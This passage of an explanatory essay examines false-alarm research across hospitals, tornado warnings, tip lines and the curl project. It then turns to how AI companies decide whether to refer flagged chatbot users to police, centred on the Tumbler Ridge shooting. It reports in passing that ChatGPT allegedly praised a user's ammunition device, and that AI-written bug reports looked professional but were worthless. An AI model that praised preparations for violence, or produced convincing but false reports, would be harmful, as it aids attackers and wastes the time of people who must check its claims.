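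False alarms can make people stop trusting an alarm, which psychologists call the *cry-wolf effect*. They can also use up the time people need for checking, even if nobody's trust has changed. Separately, people who search for something that almost never appears become more likely to overlook it, even if no alarm has ever misled them. In all three cases nobody acts on a real danger, so the causes are easy to confuse after a disaster.

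### Laboratory experiments

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told volunteers that they were about to receive a painful electric shock, then cancelled it. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, he found that every false alarm made the warnings seem less trustworthy. Most later research builds on his 1984 book about these experiments. But someone can doubt a fire alarm and still leave the building, so a loss of trust does not prove that people will stop responding.

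James Bliss measured responses directly, beginning with his doctoral dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (1993). In an experiment he published with two colleagues in 1995, people faced alarms while doing another task. About nine in ten responded at roughly the rate at which alarms were real, so if a quarter were real, they responded to about a quarter of all alarms. Most of the others responded to nearly all the alarms or to almost none.

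Matching the response rate to the alarm's reliability is usually a mistake. Suppose 75% of alarms are real, and a person who can't tell which ones responds to 75% of them at random. She makes the right choice 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), but she would be right 75% of the time if she responded to every alarm. When only 25% of alarms are real, matching means ignoring three quarters of the real emergencies. She should then respond every time if a miss is much worse than a needless response, and never if the two are equally bad.

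In a separate series of four experiments, most participants also ignored many alarms when no more than half were real. This effect was much smaller when they could check whether an alarm was valid, even if checking took more effort. It also depended on how busy they were with other tasks. Wiczorek and Meyer found that false alarms can even make people more careful. When the risk was high, people whose alarm system gave many false alarms re-checked more often, both after an alarm and when there was none.

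Missed dangers also damage trust. Nautilus describes a 2023 online experiment in which people received ten seasonal forecasts and could spend points on protection against extreme weather. People who received many false alarms bought less protection than those with more accurate forecasts. When forecasts often missed extreme seasons, people bought more protection whatever the forecast said, because they no longer believed the reassuring ones. A safety team that suppresses alarms to protect its credibility could therefore lose it anyway after a well-publicised miss.

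#### Overlooking what is rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for a tool in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff look for weapons in X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. When tools were rare, they also decided sooner that a picture had none, often before they had searched long enough to find one. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

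Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 breast X-rays, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary work of a screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same X-rays as a single set, in which cancer was common, they missed about 12%.

Later experiments suggest that searchers mostly become less willing to report a target (a shift in "criterion", in signal detection theory), while their ability to tell targets from clutter ("sensitivity") stays about the same. They may therefore make fewer false alarms and look more accurate overall.

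The volunteers missed 30% of the targets when one picture in 100 held a target. In the earlier example of a chatbot monitor, fewer than one in 1,000 flags were correct, so a person reading those flags would be looking for something much rarer. But reading a conversation is different from searching a picture, so the same percentages may not apply.

### Hospitals and control rooms

Hospitals have some of the best counts of false alarms. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the monitors at 77 intensive-care beds in San Francisco for 31 days. They counted 2,558,760 alarms, including silent text messages. About 380,000 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists then examined 12,671 alarms for six dangerous heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false.

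The causes were often ordinary. A patient brushing his teeth can shake the wires enough that the signal looks like a lethal rhythm. One patient, whose heartbeat registered weakly on some of the wires, produced 45% of the alarms the nurses examined, so the figure of 88.8% might have been quite different in another month. Another patient's heart usually beat 130 to 135 times a minute, and the alarm limit was 130. Nobody raised the limit or silenced a second alarm for his irregular rhythm, and he set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

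Even when an alarm was true, the patient seldom needed treatment. The monitors gave 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. Excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped every episode, only 12 were true alarms for episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died.

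These counts show how many alarms nurses have to ignore, but not whether they ignore real emergencies as a result. In 2010 a patient at a well-known American hospital died after several alarms for a low heart rate, and nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. Federal investigators blamed alarm fatigue. Yet *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers still lack evidence about how strongly the number of alarms affects fatigue, and do not agree on how to measure it.

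Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that they took longer to respond to an alarm if they had heard more alarms that needed no action in the previous two hours. This is better evidence than *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 German nurses in early 2024. The survey found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between nurses who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer, but it was small and relied on self-reports, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

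People may respond less after false alarms because they trust the alarms less, but it may also be because they have less time. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a review of earlier research, reports that responding to alarms takes up 35% of an intensive-care nurse's working time. A nurse who fully believes an alarm will still be late if she is dealing with another one.

Air traffic controllers also get many false alerts that aircraft are on course to collide. Some investigators had partly blamed a cry-wolf effect for collisions, so Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for one in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* and found little sign of it. Controllers can see the aircraft on their radar screens, so they can check the alerts themselves.

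#### Reducing the alarms

Drew and colleagues recommend monitors that use all seven available views of the heart's electrical activity, since one clean view was sometimes enough to reveal a false alarm. Staff normally saw only two. They also recommend configurable delays before alarms sound. In one unit, 91% of alarms for a possible shortage of blood to the heart lasted no more than a minute, which is the minimum duration for the diagnosis. Waiting a minute would have prevented nearly all of these alarms, but the real ones would have sounded a minute late.

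Whalen and colleagues (2014) tested changes to the alarms on a heart unit at Boston Medical Center. Staff widened some alarm limits, silenced minor alarms that usually stopped by themselves, and required an immediate response to the important ones that remained. The number of audible alarms fell by 89%. The hospital reported no harm to patients, but serious harm from a missing alarm would be rare, so a trial on one unit might not detect it.

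### Tornado warnings

About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) studied casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. After allowing for a tornado's strength and other factors, they found that expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher, and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, in places where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher.

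Simmons and Sutter's study is the strongest real-world evidence that false alarms lead to deaths, but the evidence is indirect. They counted deaths and injuries but could not see whether people had ignored the warnings. Places with more false alarms may also differ from other places in ways their data did not capture.

Some forecasters are much more certain. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, the Alabama forecaster James Spann says he has no doubt that false alarms killed people in 2011, when almost 80% of the warnings in Birmingham were false. He may be right, but 80% is close to the national average, so the false alarm rate does not explain why 2011 was so much deadlier than other years.

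Surveys have given conflicting results. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues surveyed people within a month of a tornado warning, while they could still remember what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter. But a county's false alarm record did not predict how common people there thought false alarms were. This casts some doubt on lost trust as the cause, because people did not know how often the warnings had been wrong.

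Lim, Liu and Egnoto, in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States in 2016 and found that a county's false-alarm record did not predict whether they took protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were more likely to act. But the range of these county records was limited. On average, about 87% of a county's warnings had been false, and about 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning in five years had been false. The surveys therefore provide little evidence about how people would respond to warnings that were usually right.

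People also disagree with forecasters about what counts as a false alarm. If a tornado misses the warned area and destroys a barn in the next county, the Weather Service counts the warning as a false alarm, but a resident may see it as a narrow escape, which could easily make her more careful. Trainor and colleagues also reviewed research on hurricanes and floods, much of which found that false alarms had little or no effect on what people did.

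A siren in the small town of Carnation, Washington, produced both reactions. It warns residents if a dam upstream fails, and it went off by mistake eight times in four years. The first time, in 2020, residents fled and traffic blocked the roads. During later false alarms, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found nobody else there. One resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether the alarm was real, but the director of the local senior centre said the experience had left her staff better prepared.

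#### Stating the probability

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested whether adding a probability to warnings helps people respond to them. Volunteers decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, and faced a large penalty if they left the roads unsalted and the temperature fell below freezing. A computer gave them advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Volunteers made better decisions and followed the advice more often when they were told the probability of freezing. Making false alarms slightly less common did not significantly improve either.

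One likely reason is that a forecast of a 30% chance of freezing is not wrong when the night stays warm. The volunteers could also judge for themselves whether 30% was enough to justify salting the roads. However, this was a game about roads, and someone with a tornado approaching has less time to think about percentages. An engineer reading a safety team's report without time pressure is more like the volunteers.

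Since 2012 the Weather Service has put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms. The share of warnings that are false alarms has fallen, but so has the share of tornadoes that forecasters warn about in advance. Signal detection theory predicts this result when people demand stronger evidence without getting better evidence. Whether the change saves lives depends on the size of the cry-wolf effect, which researchers have not settled.

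### Tips about violence

On 5 January 2018, a woman who knew a 19-year-old named Nikolas Cruz called the FBI's national tip line. She described his guns, his wish to kill people and his disturbing online posts, and said she feared he would shoot people at a school. Staff did not pass the tip to the FBI's Miami office. On 14 February, Cruz killed 17 people at his former high school in Parkland, Florida.

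The call-taker found an earlier tip about a YouTube user named "nikolas cruz", who had written that he was going to be a "professional school shooter". Agents had closed that case because they could not identify him. The two tips came from unconnected people, and the new caller could have told agents who the YouTube user was. The call-taker discussed the new tip with a supervisor, and they closed it.

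No public evidence shows that earlier false tips made the call-taker doubt this one. False-alarm fatigue is a possible explanation, since the tip line received more than a million calls and online messages a year and nearly all of them led nowhere. But the FBI said its staff had not followed its procedures, and poor training or a bad decision by the supervisor would also fit the facts.

School tip lines show that a busy system can still find serious cases. Thulin and colleagues (2024) studied about 18,000 tips that North Carolina students and others sent to an anonymous reporting system over four years. About a tenth mentioned firearms, and staff classed roughly half of those as urgent threats to life. The system's operators credit it with stopping six planned school attacks, or about one for every 3,000 tips. They also count more than 100 cases in which a tip led to help for someone about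 to attempt suicide.

Nobody can be sure all six attacks would have happened, and the organisation that runs the system has an interest in its success. Still, most of the tips that weren't about an attack were hardly false alarms. Many were about bullying, self-harm or drugs, which a school would want to know about anyway. Staff who often find useful tips have a reason to keep reading them.

Police who investigate online child sexual abuse have a harder time. American law requires internet platforms to report apparent abuse to a national clearinghouse, which received about 36 million reports in 2023. Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) found that officers could not tell which reports to investigate first. Platforms often left out basic details, and a report that would lead to a child in danger could look like one about a tasteless meme. In early 2026 an investigator testified in New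 Mexico's case against Meta that many of the company's tips were "junk". Officers complained that automated moderation was producing large numbers of junk tips.

These officers still believe the tips matter, but they don't have time to read them. A platform that reports anything doubtful protects itself and passes the work to someone else. An AI company that refers more users to the police may add to the same backlog.

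### The curl project

An unusually well-documented case in software security comes from curl, a free program for transferring data that is built into billions of phones, cars and other devices. A small team maintains it under its founder, Daniel Stenberg. In 2019 the project began paying rewards for reports of security flaws. Over nearly seven years the programme paid more than $100,000 and uncovered 87 real vulnerabilities.

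More than 15% of reports used to be correct. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg wrote that only about 5% of that year's reports had proved genuine, and that about 20% were "AI slop", his term for worthless reports written with AI. The AI slop reports looked professional, so the maintainers could spend hours proving that a flaw did not exist.

LWN describes several remedies that Stenberg tried. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked somewhat better, but not well enough. At the end of January 2026 the project stopped paying for reports.

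AI tools were finding real flaws at the same time. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, counted six reports in one week, of which two were obvious slop and one was a real problem. All three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication had come from AI-powered tools, so the team would have missed them if it had rejected every report that involved AI.

By spring 2026 the slop had almost disappeared. Reports arrived about twice as often as in 2025, and the share that proved correct was back to 15% or 16%. Ending the rewards may have discouraged people who were only after money. But maintainers of many other projects noticed the same improvement, so better AI models were probably an important cause.

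The better reports created even more work. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, listed 18 vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, five more than a week earlier. The maintainers were so tired that they refused all vulnerability reports in July. They came back rested and saw no sign of harm, though Stenberg acknowledged they could not yet know whether attackers had benefited.

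In October the project fixed 22 vulnerabilities in one release. The worst, which a researcher at Anthropic had found with the company's new AI scanner, could in principle have let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. In November the project received 45 more supposed vulnerabilities from the scanner in a single email. The maintainers agreed that five were vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs at all. The remaining report was factually wrong, and its recommended change would have created the flaw it described.

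The scanner's false-alarm rate was therefore 89% if only vulnerabilities count as valid reports, but 9% if any real fault counts. A manager who saw only the 89% figure might switch the scanner off and lose 41 useful reports, while one who saw only the 9% figure might not understand why the maintainers were exhausted.

The curl team mainly lost time. It kept checking reports when 95% of them were wrong, and it was most overloaded after the reports had improved. Since the autumn, it has asked people to submit less serious reports publicly so that volunteers can help check them.

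The case also shows how quickly a rule of thumb can become outdated. In 2025, the long-winded style of an AI-written report was decent evidence that the report was worthless. By late 2026, every recent report showed signs of AI, so maintainers could no longer use the style to tell good reports from bad ones. A maintainer who still rejected reports for their style would have dismissed some that described real vulnerabilities.

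### Choosing a remedy

| Problem | Where the evidence is good | Where it is mostly an assumption | What may help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost trust | Laboratory tasks with unreliable alarms | Floods and tip lines; researchers disagree about tornadoes | Fewer false alarms, stated probabilities, a quick way to check |
| Lost time | Intensive care, reports of online child abuse, curl | The Parkland tip | Better filters, fuller reports, more people to check them |
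| Overlooking rare cases | Searches of pictures and X-rays | Reading text, such as flagged conversations | Planted cases with feedback |

A remedy for one problem can make another worse. Hiring more reviewers gives each one more time, but each will also see fewer real cases and may find it harder to stay alert. Asking for fuller reports saves checking time but may discourage a frightened witness who has only one detail to offer. Sometimes the person who raised the alarm needs help, rather than the people who heard it. Israel's chief of staff reportedly lost influence after the alert of May 1973. A colleague might have defended him if they had judged his warning by the evidence available at the time.

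Planting known examples is the best-supported way to help people stop overlooking rare dangers. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of searching with common targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again. Many airports already insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays their staff examine. An AI company could add known examples of dangerous conversations to a reviewer's queue. This would also show how many the reviewer misses, which is seldom clear from ordinary work.

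The tests have to look like real cases, and reviewers should not know in advance which cases are tests. In Carnation, the dam siren sounds every Wednesday at noon as a test. Children learn to ignore it then, so they would probably stay where they were if the dam failed at noon on a Wednesday.

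## When should AI companies act on users who seem unserious or unskilled?

A reviewer with time to read a flagged conversation still has to decide whether the user is serious. People write alarming things to chatbots as jokes, in anger or for a story, and some who do intend harm seem too incompetent to carry it out. Police and bodyguards have dealt with similar doubts for much longer than AI companies, mostly about letters and phone calls.

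### Making a threat and posing one

Threat assessors, who judge whether someone is likely to attack, distinguish between *making* a threat (saying you will hurt somebody) and *posing* one (moving towards doing it). Most people who make threats don't pose one, and some of the most dangerous people never make any.

The best-known evidence comes from the US Secret Service. *Assassination in the United States* (Fein and Vossekuil, 1999) studied 83 people who had attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent public figure since 1949. Fewer than a tenth had sent a threat to the target or the police. Many had said something to relatives, friends or colleagues, or had written about the target in a diary.

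School attackers are similar. In *The Final Report and Findings of the Safe School Initiative* (2002), the Secret Service and the US Department of Education examined 37 attacks by current or former students between 1974 and 2000. Only 17% of the attackers had threatened their target directly. But before 81% of the attacks, at least one other person knew that the attacker was considering or planning it, and that person was nearly always a friend, schoolmate or sibling.

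The Secret Service's *Averting Targeted School Violence* (2021) covers 67 plots that somebody discovered in time, and nearly all the plotters had told others what they intended. The proportion is probably lower among plotters in general, because many of these plots were discovered through what the plotters said. A plotter who kept quiet was more likely to reach the school and so be left out of the study.

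Threat assessors use the term *leakage* for telling a third party about an intent to harm someone. Telling a chatbot is closer to leakage than to a threat because the message isn't sent to the intended victim. AI companies therefore hold a type of evidence that investigators often used to find only after an attack, by reading a diary or interviewing a friend.

These studies measured the share of attackers who had talked beforehand. A reviewer needs to know what share of the people who talk this way go on to attack, which is far smaller because attacks are so rare. If 8 of a country's 10 school attackers in a decade told a classmate, but 80,000 other pupils said something similar without meaning it, only about one in 10,000 of the pupils who talked this way went on to attack.

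Dewey Cornell and colleagues (2004) tested a way of sorting such remarks in 35 Virginia schools, where pupils made 188 threats in one year. Staff judged 70% of the threats *transient*, meaning that the pupil had spoken in anger or as a joke and had no lasting wish to hurt anyone. As far as the principals knew, nobody carried out the violence they had threatened. Staff decided mostly by talking to the pupil and to witnesses. A reviewer at an AI company has to make the same judgment from text, because they can't call the user in to talk.

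Assessing a threat correctly doesn't help much if the assessment doesn't affect the response. In January 2010 snow closed an airport in northern England, and a frustrated passenger named Paul Chambers joked on Twitter that he would blow it "sky high". The airport's security staff graded the threat as not credible, but their procedure required them to tell the police anyway. Officers arrested Chambers, a court convicted him, and he lost his job. The High Court quashed the conviction two and a half years after the tweet.

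Threat assessors give less weight to how a person phrases a threat than to what he has been doing. They ask whether he has acquired a weapon, studied a possible target or rehearsed, and whether people close to him have become worried. A dark joke without any of these signs is probably just a joke, but if the person has just bought a gun and asked when a particular school lets its pupils out, the joke deserves a prompt check, however flippant it sounds.

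### The Tumbler Ridge account

Over several days in June 2025, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. After OpenAI's software flagged the account, about a dozen employees discussed it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. Some saw signs of possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact Canadian police. The managers decided against it, and the company banned the account.

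The government of British Columbia, which is suing OpenAI, alleges that the review team recommended a referral and that the company's leaders refused, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026). This is a stronger version of the story. It is an ordinary disagreement when some employees in a group of a dozen are worried, but a manager would find it much harder to explain rejecting a recommendation from the team whose job is to make one. The lawsuit does not corroborate the *Journal*'s reporting, though, because the province relies for this claim on whistleblowers who spoke to the newspaper, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). Both versions may come from the same few people.

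#### The test OpenAI used

The company has described its test in two ways. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that a referral required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". In her letter of 26 February 2026, O'Leary wrote of "credible and imminent planning". The second wording is narrower, since someone can pose a serious risk of killing people before planning anything.

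Both versions require the danger to be imminent, and in June 2025 it probably wasn't, since the attack was eight months away. If the reviewers concluded that nothing was about to happen, they may well have been right but still made the wrong decision. American naval intelligence made a similar mistake with the Pearl Harbor rumour.

Imminence is a sensible test for a police officer deciding whether to break down a door, but it is less suitable for a company deciding whether to tell the police. Police can visit, talk to the family, check who owns guns and come back in a month, and most of these steps are more useful before a threat becomes imminent.

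The ban also meant that OpenAI could no longer see what a user whom some of its own staff thought dangerous was doing. She opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but O'Leary acknowledged that the company found this account only after the police released the shooter's name.

If the system had worked, reviewers would have had a somewhat stronger sign than the first one. It is unusual for someone banned for violent content to return and resume the same subject, although many banned users presumably come back for help with homework. A reviewer could also have read the two sets of conversations together.

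OpenAI and the gaming platform Roblox each had a piece of the evidence. The Decoder reports that the shooter allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on Roblox. Many teenagers play violent games and some write violent fiction, so either sign alone is weak. The two together would have been stronger evidence, but nobody could see both.

#### The attack and the new criteria

On 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old shooter killed two members of her family at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

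According to O'Leary's letter, the company's reviewers used to look for a target, a means and a time. They can now refer a user who has not discussed all three if they still see a potential risk of imminent violence, which gives them more freedom to infer imminence. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult cases.

The Secret Service's findings support this change. A person who is confiding in someone or something has no reason to supply a date and an address. Requiring a target, a means and a time also favours the wrong cases, because a bored prankster can easily invent all three, for example by writing that he will attack the town hall with a shotgun at noon on Friday.

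O'Leary wrote in her letter that the company had brought in experts "several months" earlier to help refine the criteria, so it had apparently begun to loosen them before the attack. She didn't mention anyone reviewing again the accounts that had been banned under the stricter rules. Reviewing only the cases that staff had argued about would have been a modest job. According to O'Leary, the June 2025 account would meet the new criteria, so a second review in the autumn might have led to a referral before the attack.

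### Would a call have prevented the attack?

In its lawsuit, the province argues, "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." The RCMP (Royal Canadian Mounted Police) is the national force and also polices Tumbler Ridge. The claim is easy to accept because "could" covers even a small chance, but it is much less clear how likely a call was to help.

The police already knew the shooter. After the attack, the RCMP said officers had visited the family home several times over the years because of mental health concerns. They had also once seized guns there, which they later returned to their lawful owner. On one view, this makes it less important that OpenAI did not call the police, because officers had more direct evidence than OpenAI did and had used their powers without preventing the attack.

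It also makes the call potentially more valuable. OpenAI saw violent writing by someone it knew little else about, and the police knew of a troubled teenager in a home that had contained guns. Each would have learned something from the other. The company's report would have been independent of anything the family or neighbours had told the police, and it would have concerned violence against other people. A company that considers only whether its own evidence is conclusive will overlook what the police might add.

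A warning can reach the police and still not prevent a killing. In 1969 a student told a therapist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist told the campus police, who briefly detained the student but released him because he seemed rational. The student killed Tarasoff about two months later. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens.

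OpenAI denies that it has any such duty. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, describes a motion of 7 December in which the company argued that it is not in the position of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. The comparison with therapy is imperfect for both sides. A therapist knows a few dozen patients by name and can ask them what they meant, whereas OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and mostly can't ask them. But OpenAI keeps a word-for-word record of its users' conversations, which therapists usually don't.

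The company also defended ChatGPT's behaviour, saying that the chatbot had refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures are a reasonable answer to the charge that the chatbot simply went along with her, but they make it harder to answer the charge that OpenAI should have noticed, because very few users can have had 1,800 refusals. If most of the refusals came before the ban, reviewers had access to a highly unusual pattern. If most came afterwards, her second account was producing such a pattern and nobody connected that account with the first.

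Other evidence about the conversations is less favourable to OpenAI. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes a November *Mother Jones* report, based on unnamed sources, that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device the shooter had made. If the report is accurate, she had gone from describing violence to preparing equipment for it, which threat assessors would take much more seriously. But if the exchange was on the second account, the reviewers who debated the case in June could not have known about it.

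#### The lawsuits

No court has yet decided whether OpenAI was negligent. Thirty new plaintiffs joined the litigation in September 2026, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. In The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026), British Columbia's premier, David Eby, says the new cases came after OpenAI walked away from mediation. The province filed its own suit in San Francisco on 21 September, seeking damages and a court order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence.

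OpenAI first tried to move the dispute to Canada. In September, it argued that a British Columbian court could better judge the questions the shooting raises about local policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). This argument is partly a legal tactic, but it also fairly describes how many institutions had a chance to intervene.

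On 3 December, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the shooter's conversations entirely secret. She ordered the plaintiffs to file their complaints and briefs publicly on 8 December, with narrow redactions, while the parties negotiate over the complete logs. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively.

Anyone who reads the logs now will do so with hindsight. A fairer test would be to take only what reviewers had in June 2025, mix it with, say, 50 flagged conversations from users who never hurt anyone, and ask experienced threat assessors who didn't recognise the case which accounts they would refer. OpenAI's decision would look bad if they picked out the Tumbler Ridge account along with two or three others, but more like bad luck if they picked it out along with 30 others. In that second case, the company would face a harder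 question about whether to refer all 31.

### What a lower threshold costs

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police or other authorities between July and September 2026. The company announced this in a post on 30 October, adding that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the post gives no earlier figure for comparison, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests or charges.

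Two hundred referrals is a small number for a service with hundreds of millions of users, at most about one for every million. It is still many more than the 28 emergency requests for user data that governments made in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that OpenAI now contacts the authorities about possible emergencies far more often than they contact it.

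To support its claim about violent plots, the company linked to two news stories. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer who had allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

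Those dates put his arrest around 20 June, so this referral came before the quarter in which OpenAI counted its 200. It illustrates what a referral can do, but it is not evidence about how the 200 turned out. The arrest also doesn't settle whether he was dangerous. He may have been about to murder a child, in which case the referral was plainly worth making. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not easily tell whether the chatbot had been helping with a plan, playing a part in a story or trying to talk him out of it.

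The case also shows why the harm of a false alarm is hard to quantify. The threshold for acting depends on that harm, but a company that refers a user to the police doesn't choose how the police respond. One force might send an officer to knock on the door, and another might hold the person for two months. Even a visit can be dangerous if the officers are armed and the person is in a mental health crisis. A company with users in every country would arguably need a different threshold for each one, and should at least find out what the police there usually do.

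OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing what happened after each referral. Even complete figures would leave some doubt, because a visit that prevents an attack can look like a false alarm, as Israel's alert in May 1973 perhaps did. Still, it would help to know how often officers found a weapon or a written plan, and how often they already had a file on the person. OpenAI could also check a sample of the users it banned but did not refer, to see whether any later appeared in the news.

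#### Anthropic's reports to the police

Cases like these can remain uncertain even after a company reports them. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, uses press accounts to describe two that Anthropic reported. In one, a Claude user wrote on a Friday in August 2026 that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. The company told the San Francisco police the following Tuesday and banned him. He told a local newspaper that he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him.

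About six weeks later, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up the county sheriff's office, and the next night she said she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, people reviewed them, and the company reported her. Deputies arrested her, and she faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

Both users named a target and a weapon, so they would probably have come close to meeting OpenAI's old test as well as its new one. Either explanation could be true, since people do joke about killing executives and do write things in diaries that they would never carry out. But a person who had meant it would have every reason to offer the same excuse after an arrest. The police can check whether the woman had bought a gun, which is much better evidence than her account of what she was doing.

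Anthropic said the San Francisco report showed its safeguards process "working as intended". The delay from Friday to Tuesday was long if the threat was real, and the company needs another justification for the report if it thought the threat was probably a joke. Anthropic may also be quicker to report threats against its own staff than against strangers, which would be natural but hard to defend as a policy. Outsiders can't tell because the company, as Brinsa complains, has not published its threshold or explained who applies it.

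#### Reviewers and confidences

Lowering the threshold for action first adds to reviewers' workload. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search millions of messages and cannot keep up. One former member felt as if she read people's diaries for a living, and the woman in Florida believed she was writing something close to a diary. If OpenAI flags more conversations without hiring more reviewers, each will have less time for the next account like the one in Tumbler Ridge.

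A legal duty to warn could greatly increase the number of doubtful tips that police receive about violence. Companies make these referrals voluntarily, which is partly why there are so few. They are required to report apparent child sexual abuse, and OpenAI filed 126,597 of those reports in the first half of 2026. If a company could lose a lawsuit over every violent person it failed to report, it would probably send police a similar volume of tips about violence, many of them doubtful. A court could reduce this risk by considering whether the company's review was reasonable, and not only whether it missed someone.

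Privacy matters here for its own sake, and users can't easily tell when they lose it. When a government asks for someone's data, OpenAI (2026) requires valid legal process or a good-faith belief that there is an emergency with a danger of death or serious injury. In a referral, the company's own staff decide to contact the police without being asked. The user normally has no chance to explain a joke or a story before the police hear about it.

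People who know that a company may report them may stop confiding. The best evidence on this comes from therapy. After the Tarasoff ruling, many American states adopted some form of duty to warn, at different times. Griffin Edwards's *Doing Their Duty* (2014) compared the states and estimated that mandatory laws raised homicides by about 5%. Edwards suggests that patients with violent thoughts avoided treatment, or that therapists avoided the subject.

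That is one study, and states that adopted such laws may have differed from the others in ways he could not measure. Its result also may not apply to chatbots, which are not trained therapists and may do less good for the people who confide in them. But it is a serious reason not to assume that more reporting necessarily reduces violence. A lonely 17-year-old who stops telling ChatGPT about her violent thoughts may tell a friend instead or tell no one.

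She may also take them to another chatbot. According to OpenAI's motion, the Tumbler Ridge shooter complained about updates to ChatGPT in the autumn of 2025, wrote that she would use a different AI model, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%. As a defendant, OpenAI has a reason to emphasise this, but the story is believable. Stricter rules at one company can move a dangerous user to a less careful one, where nobody may be monitoring her conversations.

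#### Steps short of the police

Companies can do more than ban users or call the police. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) describes several other options that OpenAI has added. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically if the user seems fixated on violence, and if this happens repeatedly, the company may pause the account. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence.

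These milder steps need less evidence than a referral, and a parent who receives an alert may know whether the teenager owns a gun or is writing a screenplay. An alert would not have helped in June 2025, because OpenAI introduced parental controls only that autumn, and a parent has to link the accounts beforehand. Alerts are also unsuitable when the parent is the cause of the problem or the intended target.

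Ending a conversation is the least harmful of these steps, but it can interfere with the others. If software cuts a user off at the first sign of a fixation, he can't reveal that he has a weapon, or that he was asking for a novel he is writing. It makes sense for the chatbot to stop helping at once, and for a person to read what has already been said before the company closes the case.

### Attackers who need help

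Unlike an unserious attacker, an unskilled one may be sincere but seem unable to do much damage, like the man who wanted to shut off a town's water and asked what a valve was for. Such questions show that he lacks basic knowledge, but this is less reassuring when a chatbot can supply it.

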